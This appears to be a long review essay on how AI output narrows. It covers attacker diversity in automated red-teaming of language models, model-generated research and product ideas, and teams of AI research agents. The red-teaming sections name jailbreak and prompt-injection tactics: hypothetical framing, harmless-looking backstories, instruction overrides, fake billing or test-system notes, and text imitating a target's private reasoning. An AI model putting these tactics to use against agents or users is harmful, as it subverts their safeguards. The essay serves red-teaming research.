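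Runs 1 and 3 finished with the same ADR but very different mixtures of strategies. In run 1, 79% of successful attacks used hypothetical framing. In run 3, successful attacks mainly used hypothetical framing (32%), harmless-looking backstories (30%), requests for the content in another format (19%) and attempts to override the target's instructions (17%). The entropy of these shares corresponds to about two effective strategies in run 1 and about four in run 3. A red team would probably prefer run 3's attacker, but ADR does not distinguish between them. The strategy labels are rough because a program assigned each attack to the nearest of seven short descriptions, using the same encoder that supplied the distances.

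Attack length accounts for part of the decline. Even before training, longer attacks on the same request tended to be closer together in embedding space, and training made attacks longer. When Tava compared only pairs of similar length, the final ADR values rose to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, which still indicate narrowing, but less of it.

The stopping point may also exaggerate the loss slightly. Tava decided to end the runs, partly for budget reasons, after seeing ADR in all three fall clearly below 0.75, the preset threshold for a meaningful reduction. ADR fluctuated between updates, and run 1 had recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 before falling again.

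### Six possible causes

In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) used three new runs to look for the source of the narrowing. One repeated the co-training, another kept the target frozen, and the third co-trained both models but halved the attacker's learning rate, which controls the size of its training steps.

| | Co-trained | Frozen target | Half learning rate |
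|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Successful attacks after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Successful attacks after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

Halving the learning rate delayed the loss of diversity but did not improve the trade-off between attack success and diversity. After 12 updates, the attacker seemed to have kept almost all of its diversity, but it had also learned much less than the others. At points where 40% to 50% of its attacks succeeded, its ADR averaged 0.75, compared with 0.93 for the co-trained attacker.

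The attacker narrowed even against a frozen target, so narrowing does not require the target to learn during training. This learning was the first explanation considered, because a target that learns to refuse familiar attacks might leave the attacker with fewer that work. ADR first fell below 0.75 at update 10 with the frozen target and at update 16 with co-training, so Tava concludes that updating the target delays narrowing by about six updates.

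The six-update delay could partly be luck, because this comparison uses only one seed for each setting. The new co-trained and frozen-target runs already differed by 0.16 in ADR after two updates, before the target had trained in either of them. The new co-trained run was also unusually slow to narrow. In the three original co-trained runs, ADR first fell below 0.75 at updates 10, 11 and 12, about when it did with the frozen target. The frozen-target run did narrow further than those runs by update 12, when their ADR was still 0.70 to 0.76.

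A second possibility is that some attacks work better than others, whatever the training does. To test this, Tava matched each new attack to the most similar attack on the same request from the previous update. New attacks whose closest match had succeeded were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed. The advantage was similar in all three runs and did not clearly shrink after the target trained.

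The source of that advantage is unknown. The target may be weak against certain framings, or the single classifier that judged every attack may count too many replies to those framings as harmful. No person checked its decisions. Training could also create some of the advantage, because an attacker that writes thousands of attacks of one kind may get better at writing them.

The third candidate is the success reward, which could amplify any such advantage by making successful patterns more common in the next batch. In all 72 updates of the original runs, successful attacks were less varied than the full set of attacks. Over the first three updates, the mean distance among successful attacks was 73% to 87% of the mean distance among all attacks, depending on the run. An attacker that learns to imitate its successes should therefore produce less varied attacks. However, the 72 comparisons are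 weaker evidence than 72 independent ones would be, because they come from only three runs and each update builds on the last.

In the new co-trained run, the most common four-word opening appeared in 7% to 16% of training attacks between updates 7 and 11, and in 83% to 88% over the last four updates. Late in training, attacks with this opening succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%. The attacker thus lost most of its variety to an approach that worked only ten percentage points more often, much as the KL-regularized optimum turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability.

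One result fits this explanation poorly. If the reward amplifies success, strategies that are overrepresented among winning attacks should become more common in the next batch. The correlation between a strategy's overrepresentation and its growth was close to zero in the original runs (0.15, 0.09 and −0.01), though it was higher in the new runs (0.30 to 0.65). The broad strategy labels may hide reinforcement of narrower patterns, such as particular openings. Tava did not measure whether an update made specific winning attacks more probable, and so calls the reward explanation consistent with the records but untested.

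Two possible technical causes mattered less. Each update used at most 512 of the roughly 1,200 to 1,500 attacks with a nonzero advantage, but Tava ruled out that the selection happened to favor one kind of attack, because the selected attacks were as varied as the rest. The attacker with half the learning rate had only small updates and still lost about 30% of its spread, so the loss doesn't require a few very large updates that push the attacker into a narrow region it can't easily leave. Large updates may still have made the frozen-target run lose spread sooner, since its first two were by far the biggest of its early updates.

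The last possible explanation for the apparent loss of diversity is the measurement itself. Adjusting for length raised the final ADR from 0.552 to 0.68 in the co-trained run, from 0.519 to 0.57 with the frozen target, and from 0.705 to 0.84 with half the learning rate. In the last case, length may account for about half of the apparent loss. All the distances also come from a single encoder. The narrowing would not have shown up in a measure of wording, because the overlap in three-word sequences barely changed during training.

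Tava's overall explanation is that some kinds of attack succeed more often than others, and the success reward pushes the attacker toward them. The evidence supports this better than the alternatives, but a direct test would have to change the reward. That may not be straightforward, because *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that adding a diversity term to the reward improved one attacker but made another's training collapse.

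These runs measure what a success reward does to an existing assistant, not the effect of making a model helpful and safe. The attacker was already an instruction-tuned assistant, and ADR sets that assistant's diversity to 1 regardless of how much it had lost in earlier post-training. Gopher, a base model, also became less diverse when Perez and colleagues trained it, so a success reward seems able to narrow an attacker that was not aligned first. We still don't know whether an assistant loses diversity faster or further than its own base model, and a test would have to compare raw distances as well as ADR.

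### A target that learns as fast as the attacker

Each target update in Tava's experiments took only about 12 optimization steps, and a target that learned faster might have forced the attacker to keep changing. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. Its method, Self-RedTeam, has a single model play both attacker and target and learn from both roles throughout training.

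For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed target. This attacker kept returning to disinformation campaigns, even when the original request was about something else. GPT-4o sorted the attacks into a list of 35 tactics and assigned 86% of this attacker's output to one of them. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the output, and the effective number of tactics was 4.6, compared with 1.9 for the fixed-target attacker. Across three runs, the self-play attacks also stayed more varied in embedding distance, while the fixed-target attacker's became steadily more alike.

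This differs from Tava's finding that the co-trained and frozen-target runs ended close together. The target's learning speed may be one reason, but the rewards also differed. The self-play attacker earned an additional reward for keeping a request's original intent, which the fixed-target attacker kept in only about 60% of cases. The self-play attacker could also win by getting the target to refuse a harmless request. These rules give an attacker more incentive to respond to the particular request it is given.

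An adapting target was not enough by itself to keep attacks varied. Both attackers could reason privately before writing an attack, and when Liu and colleagues removed this step from self-play, the attacks were the least varied of all, including those written against the fixed target. The benefit therefore depends on the whole setup, and the experiments do not establish how much of it comes from the adapting target.

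### GPT-Red and a population of targets

OpenAI ran a much larger experiment with GPT-Red. The model started from GPT-5.5, then one of the company's most capable models, and its training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Its main task was prompt injection against agents that browse the web, read email, call software functions or write code. It could change only part of what the target would read, such as one email or a section of a web page. Before submitting an attack, GPT-Red could try versions of it on the target and revise them based on the responses.

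GPT-Red also trained against many targets, including a range of earlier OpenAI models. In preliminary experiments with a single target, OpenAI found that attackers often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Attackers trained against a target that didn't change during training were also more prone to collapse and did worse against unfamiliar targets. These observations agree with the smaller studies, but the paper gives no diversity scores for them.

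After training, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of prompt-injection scenarios it had not trained on, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, OpenAI reports. This success rate doesn't measure how diverse the attacks were, since one versatile trick could work in most of the scenarios.

The closest thing to a measurement of diversity is a transfer test. OpenAI trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen targets, then tried the attacks that succeeded on each target against the other eight. Many did not transfer, which OpenAI takes as a sign that the attacker had found different strategies for different models.

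The test shows that GPT-Red did not rely on a single text that worked everywhere, but it gives little evidence of how many strategies GPT-Red used. An attack that beats a weak target will often fail against a stronger one, even if the attacker uses the same approach on both. Small changes in wording can also decide whether an attack transfers. An attacker could also use nine strategies across nine targets but only one against each. That would be varied enough for training a population of models, but a developer testing one new model would want several strategies against that model.

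The paper relies on inspection for this last point. OpenAI says that GPT-Red's attempts are highly diverse even within the same environment, and that people can steer it with examples or general guidance. The paper prints eight attacks that OpenAI says it chose at random. They include a false billing instruction, a fake software error and a note presented as part of a test system. At least three contain text that imitates the target's private reasoning, a technique the paper describes as reliable against many models. Eight examples are too few to estimate how often GPT-Red uses this technique, but the repetition is a reason to count its use in a larger sample.

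The resulting defense offers some indirect evidence that GPT-Red's attacks were not very narrow. OpenAI used them to train GPT-5.6, which then resisted every attack in a collection written by human red-teamers, except one that the grader had scored wrongly. It also resisted more than half of the attacks in tests that held back whole scenarios and classes of attack. A very narrow attacker would be unlikely to prepare a model so well for unfamiliar attacks, and AdvGRPO's target fared worse on the DAN jailbreaks. But GPT-5.6 also had a great deal of other safety training and is far more capable than the model in the AdvGRPO experiment.

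GPT-Red differs from Tava's attacker in size, tools, tasks, targets and amount of training, so comparing the two cannot show which difference matters most for variety. OpenAI could help narrow this down by saving GPT-Red at intervals during training, having each version write many attacks on the same target and scenario, and reporting both ADR and the number of strategies that succeed. Repeating the training run with a single target would then show how much of the variety depends on training against a population of targets.

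## Counts and comparisons of research ideas written by models

An assistant has no reason to refuse a request for research ideas, and usually nobody has trained it on a reward for successful ones. This removes two of the three possible causes of a narrow set of ideas, so any narrowness must come from general post-training or from something that would also affect a base model.

### Two hundred ideas out of four thousand

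In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) gave the first widely cited count of how often a model repeats research ideas. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics in research on prompting, such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of any earlier idea on the same topic. Only about 200 ideas per topic, or 5%, were not duplicates. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch, and the total number of distinct ideas eventually leveled off.

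Part of that plateau follows from the counting rule. Each new idea has to differ from every earlier one, so the test gets harder as the list grows. Suppose any two ideas have the same small probability q of counting as duplicates, independently of all other pairs. The expected number that pass out of N is then

(1 − (1 − q)^N) / q

which levels off at 1/q. A total of 200 corresponds to a q of 0.5%. If a higher similarity threshold cut q to 0.1%, about 980 of the 4,000 ideas would pass. Real duplicates come in clusters, so these figures are only illustrations, but they show how a tiny change in the matching rate can multiply the count by five. Si and colleagues chose 0.8 after inspecting pairs of ideas by hand. A set of 4,000 human proposals on one topic would also level off under this rule, and they had no such set for comparison.

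The count also depends on the prompt, which included worked examples of ideas, ten related papers and the titles of all earlier ideas, with an instruction not to repeat them. The examples set a common format, which can make ideas look more alike than they are. The list of titles should have reduced repetition, which makes the low count more surprising. However, a very long list could also lead the model to repeat the same themes.

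In a blind review, 79 researchers rated the model's proposals as more novel than those of 49 human experts. Someone who sees only one of the model's ideas may be impressed without learning that the model wrote, on average, 20 ideas for each distinct one.

### A preference for combining papers

Counting duplicates doesn't show which kinds of idea are missing. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compared ideas written by models with those in 11,683 published papers, about half from three machine learning conferences and half from the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a language model extracted the central idea and identified about six earlier works that had probably led to it. Nine assistants then received the titles and abstracts of those earlier works, and each wrote one new idea with a motivation and a method.

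GPT-5.4-mini assigned each human and model idea one of seven motivations and one of seven methods. Motivations include a contradiction, a missing explanation and a "bridge" between unconnected lines of work. Methods include proving a theorem, building a tool and synthesizing existing approaches. The table gives the effective numbers of categories, calculated from the entropies that Chen and colleagues report, and the share of ideas motivated by a bridge. It includes six of the nine models.

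| Source | Effective motivations, of 7 | Effective methods, of 7 | Bridges, machine learning | Bridges, *Nature Communications* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 6.1 | 6.0 | 14% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4 | 5.5 | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 59% | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.6 | 4.2 | 74% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.5 | 5.0 | 72% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.0 | 4.9 | 72% | 54% |
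| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.9 | 4.2 | 82% | 45% |

Across both fields, bridges motivated 12% of the human ideas and 47% to 64% of each model's. Synthesis was the main method in 5% of the human ideas, compared with 23% to 39% for the models. When Chen and colleagues reduced each idea to one sentence, "integrate" was the main verb in 34% of the ideas from two of the models and in 2% of the human ones. People were about ten times as likely as the models to propose replacing a component of an existing method.

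Narrow sets of ideas were not always poor in quality. The annotator scored Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas as slightly more specific and less generic than the human ones, yet well over half of the model's machine learning ideas were bridges. Copying does not seem to explain the narrowness either. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash repeated the earlier literature on automated research less than human papers from 2026 did, especially in their approaches and research plans.

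The task itself may account for some of the gap. When a model is given six papers and asked for one idea, an obvious response is to connect them. The original prompt also included a request for a motivation that would "synthesize" the research gap. Chen and colleagues tried more neutral wording on two models, and the share of bridges fell from 50% to 45% for Qwen3-8B but rose from 52% to 55% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the word was not the main cause. However, the models still had to start from a set of papers. The human authors never received that set, because the researchers reconstructed it from the finished work.

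The human ideas had also survived experiments and peer review, and researchers may think of many more bridges than they publish. A fairer human baseline would be the first ideas that researchers write down after reading the same six abstracts.

The labels may also contain errors. Two authors checked them on 150 papers and agreed closely with the annotator, but they could see the labels while checking and had used the same papers to refine the categories. Independent labeling would probably give lower agreement. Labeling errors alone are unlikely to explain the gap between 12% and 47%, but they could affect the smaller differences between models.

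More information and more reasoning strengthened the preference for bridges. Qwen3-8B's share of bridges rose from 46% to 55% on a subset of 1,000 papers when it read summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts, and from 50% to 71% on the full set when it reasoned before answering. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's share also rose in both cases, but by less. Chen and colleagues call the versions without reasoning "base" models, but they are post-trained assistants, so comparing them with the reasoning versions does not isolate the effect of post-training.

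### Better products, closer together

Product ideas are easier to evaluate than research ideas because potential customers can rate them. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) used 200 ideas that business students had written in 2021 for products that would sell to college students for $50 or less. GPT-4 wrote another 200, half from the same prompt the students were given and half from a prompt that included six successful earlier ideas. College-age raters estimated how likely they would be to buy each product.

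| Source | Average purchase probability | Ideas among the 40 best rated | Average similarity within the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (200 ideas) | 40.4% | 5 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4, students' prompt (100) | 46.4% | 15 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, with examples (100) | 49.3% | 20 | 0.43 |

GPT-4's ideas were better on average and made up 35 of the top 40, but they were much more alike. Differences in writing style explain little of this gap in similarity, because 80% to 90% of it remained after a model rewrote all 400 ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues also reanalyzed data from three earlier studies of idea generation and found that the models' sets were less diverse in every comparison.

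The students' extra variety was not obviously useful. The further a student's idea was from the nearest GPT-4 idea, the less likely people were to want the product. Students and GPT-4 also produced the same number of ideas above the median for both purchase intent and novelty. A company looking for one good product might accept the narrower set. In research, however, one unpopular idea can matter more than many safe ones.

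Ideas pooled from different companies' models were almost as diverse as the students' ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues mixed 25 ideas each from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The mean embedding distance between ideas was 0.763 in the mixture and 0.773 in the students' set, a difference that could be due to chance. The best single model in the pool scored 0.756, and the four averaged 0.736. Choosing the best model alone would therefore have given most of the pool's gain over the average model. It follows from these scores that two ideas from different companies' models were about 0.77 apart on average, roughly as far as two students' ideas.

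Bridges made up at least 47% of the ideas from every model that Chen and colleagues tested, so pooling ideas across models would not have removed the preference for them.

Generating more ideas with GPT-4o helped less than Terwiesch and colleagues suggest. Increasing the number from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average distance from a student's idea to the nearest GPT-4o idea by only about 12%, from 0.546 to 0.478. The researchers describe this as approaching human-level coverage, but they don't report how closely another group of students would have matched the same ideas.

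### Is the gap closing?

Terwiesch and colleagues conclude that more recent models produce more diverse ideas, but their results are mixed. The two models from 2023 had an average diversity score of 0.63, the four from 2024 averaged 0.70, and the three from early 2025 averaged 0.67. The apparent improvement depends heavily on the original GPT-4's low score of 0.585. One of the newest models, o3-mini, scored lowest of all, and a disproportionate number of its ideas were desk organizers. They acknowledge that diversity did not rise steadily with release date. The newest model they tested came out in February 2025.

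Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, tested newer models. They asked 99 people and 99 separate sessions of each model for ten fitness product ideas, one at a time. Each person or session could see only its own earlier ideas. To avoid mistaking shared wording for shared meaning, they had a model label every idea by fitness area, psychological need and product form, using 28 categories in all. Embedding distance made the gap in diversity between people and GPT-4o look two to three times as large as these labels did, relative to the spread of the scores.

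| Source | Combinations of categories, about 990 ideas | Categories in ten first ideas | New categories per further idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 208 | 14.3 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o | 89 | 8.7 | 1.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 9.1 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68 | 4.2 | 0.99 |

Both newer models covered fewer combinations than GPT-4o, so the problem does not seem to be fading. GPT-5.6 Sol opened nearly every session with the same kind of product. Its ten first ideas covered 4.2 categories, and ten identical ideas would have covered three, because each idea has three labels.

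Deng and colleagues also argue that the gap in starting points is growing as models advance. Only GPT-5.6 Sol, which they ran at low reasoning effort, supports this claim, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's first ideas were slightly more varied than GPT-4o's. Differences between companies may matter more than release dates.

### Fixation within a session, sameness between sessions

The last two columns of that table correspond to two mechanisms that Deng and colleagues take from research on human creativity. The first is fixation, in which early ideas constrain later ones within a session. For example, a model that starts with a smart device for tracking progress may keep proposing sensors and feedback. The second is knowledge partitioning, in which people in a group know different things. A birdwatcher and a software engineer therefore start with different ideas, whereas every session of a model draws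 on the same weights.

GPT-4o was no more fixated than people, since both added about one new category per idea out of a possible three. Its sets of ideas were narrower because its sessions started with ideas that were too similar. Similarly, in the product study, GPT-4o's diversity was 0.679 when it wrote long lists but 0.452 when each idea came from a fresh session. Seeing its earlier ideas helped the model avoid repeating them, even if they also constrained its later ones.

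Early ideas influence later ones in any model that predicts text from the preceding text, including a base model, so post-training is not needed to explain fixation. Post-training could even reduce fixation, because an assistant can follow an instruction to try something different.

The lack of partitioning is harder to explain without post-training. Deng and colleagues attribute it partly to pretraining, which combines the writing of millions of people into one probability distribution, but this doesn't remove rare ideas. Suppose 10% of people would first suggest a jump rope and 2% would suggest a hiking app for birdwatchers. A model that had learned those shares exactly would suggest the jump rope in about ten of 99 fresh sessions and the app in about two, so its sessions as a group would be as varied as the people.

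Either something must therefore concentrate the probability on common ideas, or the model must have learned a narrower distribution in the first place. Typicality bias in preference training may cause the concentration. The learned distribution may be narrower because web text about fitness products is mostly about gadgets, or because the prompt resembles only a narrow kind of page. Sampling settings are an unlikely cause for GPT-4o, which ran at a temperature of 1.0, a setting that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

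Deng and colleagues suspect that recent post-training for reliability and agentic work has made starting points more alike, but they did not test this. They did show that GPT-4o could still produce the missing ideas. When each session wrote as a different ordinary person, the set covered 208 combinations, the same as the human set.

### Forty analyses of the same data

The evidence for narrowing is weaker when models choose how to test an idea. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked two coding agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same survey data. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each completed 20 independent runs. The researchers compared these runs with 20 of the human teams, chosen at random.

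Claude Code fitted an average of 53 statistical models per run, Codex 18 and the human teams about 16. Both agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones. The researchers recorded which of 174 possible choices were used in each statistical model, such as which countries and control variables to include. They measured the overlap between two models with Jaccard similarity, the number of choices found in both divided by the number found in at least one. The median was about 0.45 for pairs of human models and for pairs from Claude Code, but 0.70 for pairs from Codex.

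Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched human methodological diversity and Claude Code exceeded it. Codex matched the human teams in the number of models it fitted, but not in how much those models differed. Claude Code's result is stronger, because its runs were as varied as separate human teams by this measure and tried many more specifications. But half of its runs used the same 13 countries as an influential earlier paper, compared with a quarter of the human teams, and both agents rarely included Eastern Europe.

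Both agents run on post-trained models, so post-training does not always leave a model with one standard approach. The task may have encouraged variety, because good statistical practice includes robustness checks, which are deliberate variations on an analysis. The agents were not asked to generate the hypothesis, so the study provides little evidence about whether they would have proposed varied ones.

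### The missing base model

All of these studies compare assistants with people. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) compares hypotheses from several companies' models, but those are assistants too. There seems to be no published comparison of research ideas from a base model and its post-trained version. Without one, the gap between models and people cannot be attributed to post-training, because a group of people differs from repeated runs of one model in many other ways. For example, each person has learned different things.

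In the nearest comparison, which used stories, *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that each instruction-tuned model's output was less diverse than its base model's on every metric. Presenting the task as a chat usually made the tuned models' stories more alike than asking them to continue a text. The chat format, which all the usual tools apply by default, could also cause some of the narrowness in research ideas. The base models often wrote repetitive text or something that wasn't a story, so a fair comparison of research ideas would have to filter out unusable ones.

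*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which tests a model trained for diversity, uses a benchmark that would suit this comparison. The benchmark supplies a set of earlier papers and asks for the title and abstract of a future one, which a base model could write by continuing a document that lists the earlier papers. Sorting the base model's and the assistant's ideas into the categories of Chen and colleagues would then directly test whether post-training causes at least one kind of narrowness. If bridges made up about 12% of the base model's ideas and half of the assistant's, post-training would be the likely cause. If they made up half of both, the cause would have to be pretraining or the task.

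## Experiments with teams of AI research agents

Most of the ideas in those comparisons were never implemented. A research agent also writes code to test its idea, runs the experiment, sees a score and decides what to try next. The agents described here had fixed weights, so further training cannot explain any narrowing of their ideas during a run. Any such narrowing must come from the model's existing preferences or from what it reads as it works, including earlier results.

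### Nine agents with and without assigned directions

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave teams of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a problem from safety research. The task was to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one, much as people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

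where each term is an accuracy. If the teacher scores 60% and correct labels would bring the student to 80%, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

In the experiment described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents worked separately but shared findings and code through a forum. One team received no suggested directions. Each agent in the other team had its own deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data.

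Claude sorted every idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training, distillation and data filtering. Wen and colleagues then calculated the Shannon entropy of the families in use across the team at each point.

The undirected team soon converged on a few families of methods, especially self-training. The directed team kept working on a wider range of methods, improved faster and reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods. Anthropic reports that the undirected team also scored almost three times as high as the human researchers.

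The agents' work remained varied even as they read one another's findings. This is more informative than their initial variety, since assigning directions guarantees some variety at the start. The difference in scores is harder to interpret, because the directions may have helped by containing useful hints rather than by differing. Giving every agent in a third team the full list of directions would test this. Each condition also had only one team, and the published error bands come from resampling agents within a team, so they do not show how much results would vary between teams.

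The 0.97 score is probably inflated, because agents could make unlimited submissions to the same test set. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on a mathematics dataset and 0.47 on a coding dataset. A leading method produced no significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system.

This problem may have suited a broad search because an agent steered away from self-training could still find other good methods. Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, including evolutionary search and a training curriculum, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93.

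### Ten alignment failures and no clear benefit from breadth

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, found no such advantage for breadth. For each of ten alignment failures, such as deception or sycophancy, they had a team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce the failure in a small open model. The agents shared a forum, a leaderboard and a literature survey that other agents had written beforehand. Across all runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

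The researchers sorted each team's methods into seven to ten families and tracked the entropy across families over a moving window of 41 methods. Averaged over the ten teams, entropy stayed near half its maximum and declined slightly, while the best scores kept rising. The researchers concluded that how broadly agents explore does not correlate with their progress.

According to their appendix, most teams settled on a single mechanism part-way through, and only the teams working on privacy, faithfulness to sources and reward hacking kept exploring to the end. Both descriptions can be true because an average doesn't show differences between teams. If all ten teams started at 50% of maximum entropy, and seven fell to 35% while three rose to 75%, the average would drop only to 47%.

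The average curves are weak evidence about whether breadth helps. Teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, which the appendix describes as the exploratory phase. But average diversity was nearly as high later, and early improvements are usually the easiest in any search. A team may also keep exploring because nothing has worked, which could hide a real benefit of breadth. *FML-bench* (2025) reports the opposite pattern. Among agents using the same underlying model, those that explored more broadly tended to perform better. Those agents also differed in how they organized their search, so the correlation does not show that breadth caused the better performance.

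Experiments that change the starting ideas are more useful. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from ideas written by experienced human researchers and found no gain over 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. But all five agents in each run that started from a human idea received the same one, so the experiment tested whether a human suggestion helps and left open whether variety does.

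A smaller experiment on jailbreaks did test variety, with seven teams in each of three conditions. Teams given five different human ideas started at 1.9 bits of entropy, or about 3.7 effective families, while teams that shared one idea started at 1.5 bits, or 2.8 families. This difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, all three groups, including the teams with no human idea, were near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families. The teams given five ideas scored no better, but their extra variety was too brief for the experiment to test whether lasting variety would have helped.

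### Possible reasons for the conflicting results

Sharing results could pull agents toward whatever is already working. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), two agents began with different kinds of experiment but converged on the same model component as results on a shared leaderboard favored it. However, both alignment studies had a forum, and the directed team in the first study stayed varied despite using one.

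Agents can also make the same choice without discussing it. In *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four Claude Opus 5.5 agents turned a base model into an assistant. Within an hour, all four had chosen the same public dataset as their main source of training examples, although they did not start writing notes for one another until almost 16 hours into the run. In *AutoScientists* (2026), five of six agents with no access to one another's work found the same first improvement within two experiments.

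Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, separated the effects of sharing and assigned roles more directly. Their agents edited a program that trains a small language model, and each setup had 200 attempts. Specialists worked on different parts of the program, such as its architecture or tokenizer. The table gives the effective number of idea clusters and the best validation loss (lower is better). The starting program's loss was 1.0810.

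| Setup | Effective idea clusters | Best loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists, shared results | 134.8 | 1.0731 |
| Ten specialists, no shared results | 121.7 | 1.0774 |
| Ten identical agents, shared results | 41.1 | 1.0745 |
| One general agent | 61.9 | 1.0754 |

Specialists stayed varied whether or not they shared results, so a shared record need not make agents converge. Specialists without a shared record made much less progress, partly because they could not see how close the best program was to the time limit. Agents with assigned roles also reached a slightly lower loss than identical agents. Each setup had only one run, and because the clusters depend on wording, they probably exaggerate the variety among agents whose prompts name different topics.

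The literature survey could also have narrowed the agents' search in the study by Chen and colleagues. For sycophancy, 98% of proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on a well-known paper. However, the survey cannot be the only cause. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before the experiments began, the pool was heavily skewed toward self-training. Further sampling and debate reduced the skew but did not remove it.

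In Chen and colleagues' tests, removing the forum lowered the best sycophancy score from 23.3% to 17.1% of the possible improvement. With internet access off, removing the survey lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, and scores from repeated runs under the same conditions differed by more than these gaps. The tests also compared scores rather than the variety of methods, so they do not show whether the forum or the survey makes agents converge on similar methods.

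The scoring rule may have discouraged new approaches in the ten-failure study. A method's score was the geometric mean of its improvements on three to five benchmarks. A new method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks but none of it on a third scores zero, while a familiar one that closes 20% on all three scores 20%. An agent trying to raise its score has good reason to refine the familiar method, even if the new one needs only a small fix. PGR is a single accuracy measure, without this penalty for failing on one benchmark. Nobody has run the same teams under both rules, so this explanation is untested.

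Coarse family labels are a less likely explanation, because the two studies used similar numbers of families. But methods with the same label can differ in useful ways. For example, many sycophancy methods combined self-distillation with activation steering, which changes a model's internal representations as it runs. An agent could improve that combination, and the new method would still belong to the same family.

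The study that found no benefit had more runs, which favors its result. It compared 30 runs per condition, and then seven teams per condition on jailbreaks, while the positive result comes from one directed team and one undirected team. The difference between those two teams was large, but another pair might show a smaller one.

Differences between the interventions may explain much of the disagreement. The vague directions maintained a division of labor while leaving each agent room to develop its own methods within a broad area. The human ideas were detailed proposals. The agents were told to implement these first and then switch to another mechanism if it clearly worked better, so the proposals only changed the starting points. Giving the jailbreak teams five broad directions and measuring whether the agents kept working on different approaches would test this explanation. For now, the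 evidence supports assigning directions on some problems, but not a general rule that more variety brings more progress.

### Different lines of code, the same kind of change

A single agent can narrow its search too. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied loops in which a model proposes a change to a program, runs the changed program and keeps the change if a score improves. The four tasks were pretraining a small language model, instruction tuning, training for mathematical reasoning, and prompt optimization. The main agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7.

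He and colleagues measured how much accepted edits differed in code text and in purpose. The average text difference over the latest 20 accepted edits stayed almost flat over 500 attempts, while the number of clusters among short descriptions of the edits fell by 50% to 70%. They call this algorithmic mode collapse. In one pretraining run, for example, the agent raised the number of warm-up steps from 200 to 240, then lowered it to 220 about 30 attempts later.

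They also sorted edits into nine mechanisms, such as architecture, data and optimizer settings. For instruction tuning, entropy across these mechanisms fell from 1.76 to 1.18 nats between attempts 30 and 300, or from 5.8 effective mechanisms to 3.3. Entropy still fell when they merged the categories into four, though by less, and it fell by more when they split them into 17. Raising the model's sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.2 barely helped.

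In their explanation, the model proposes some mechanisms more often than others, and some are accepted more often because they reliably produce small gains. Suppose 40% of proposals change the learning rate and 20% change the architecture, with acceptance rates of 30% and 10%. Learning-rate changes will then outnumber architecture changes by six to one among accepted edits, although the model proposed them only twice as often. The loop puts accepted edits into the model's next prompt, which encourages it to propose more edits like them. This process does not require any change to the model's weights.

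*Fork-and-Flush* (2026) periodically copied an agent's files into parallel branches with fresh chat histories and continued from the best branch. This beat uninterrupted runs on 13 tasks with equal computing budgets, which offers some support for the role of chat history. However, the gain could also come from choosing among several branches.

### More variety, and gains that transfer

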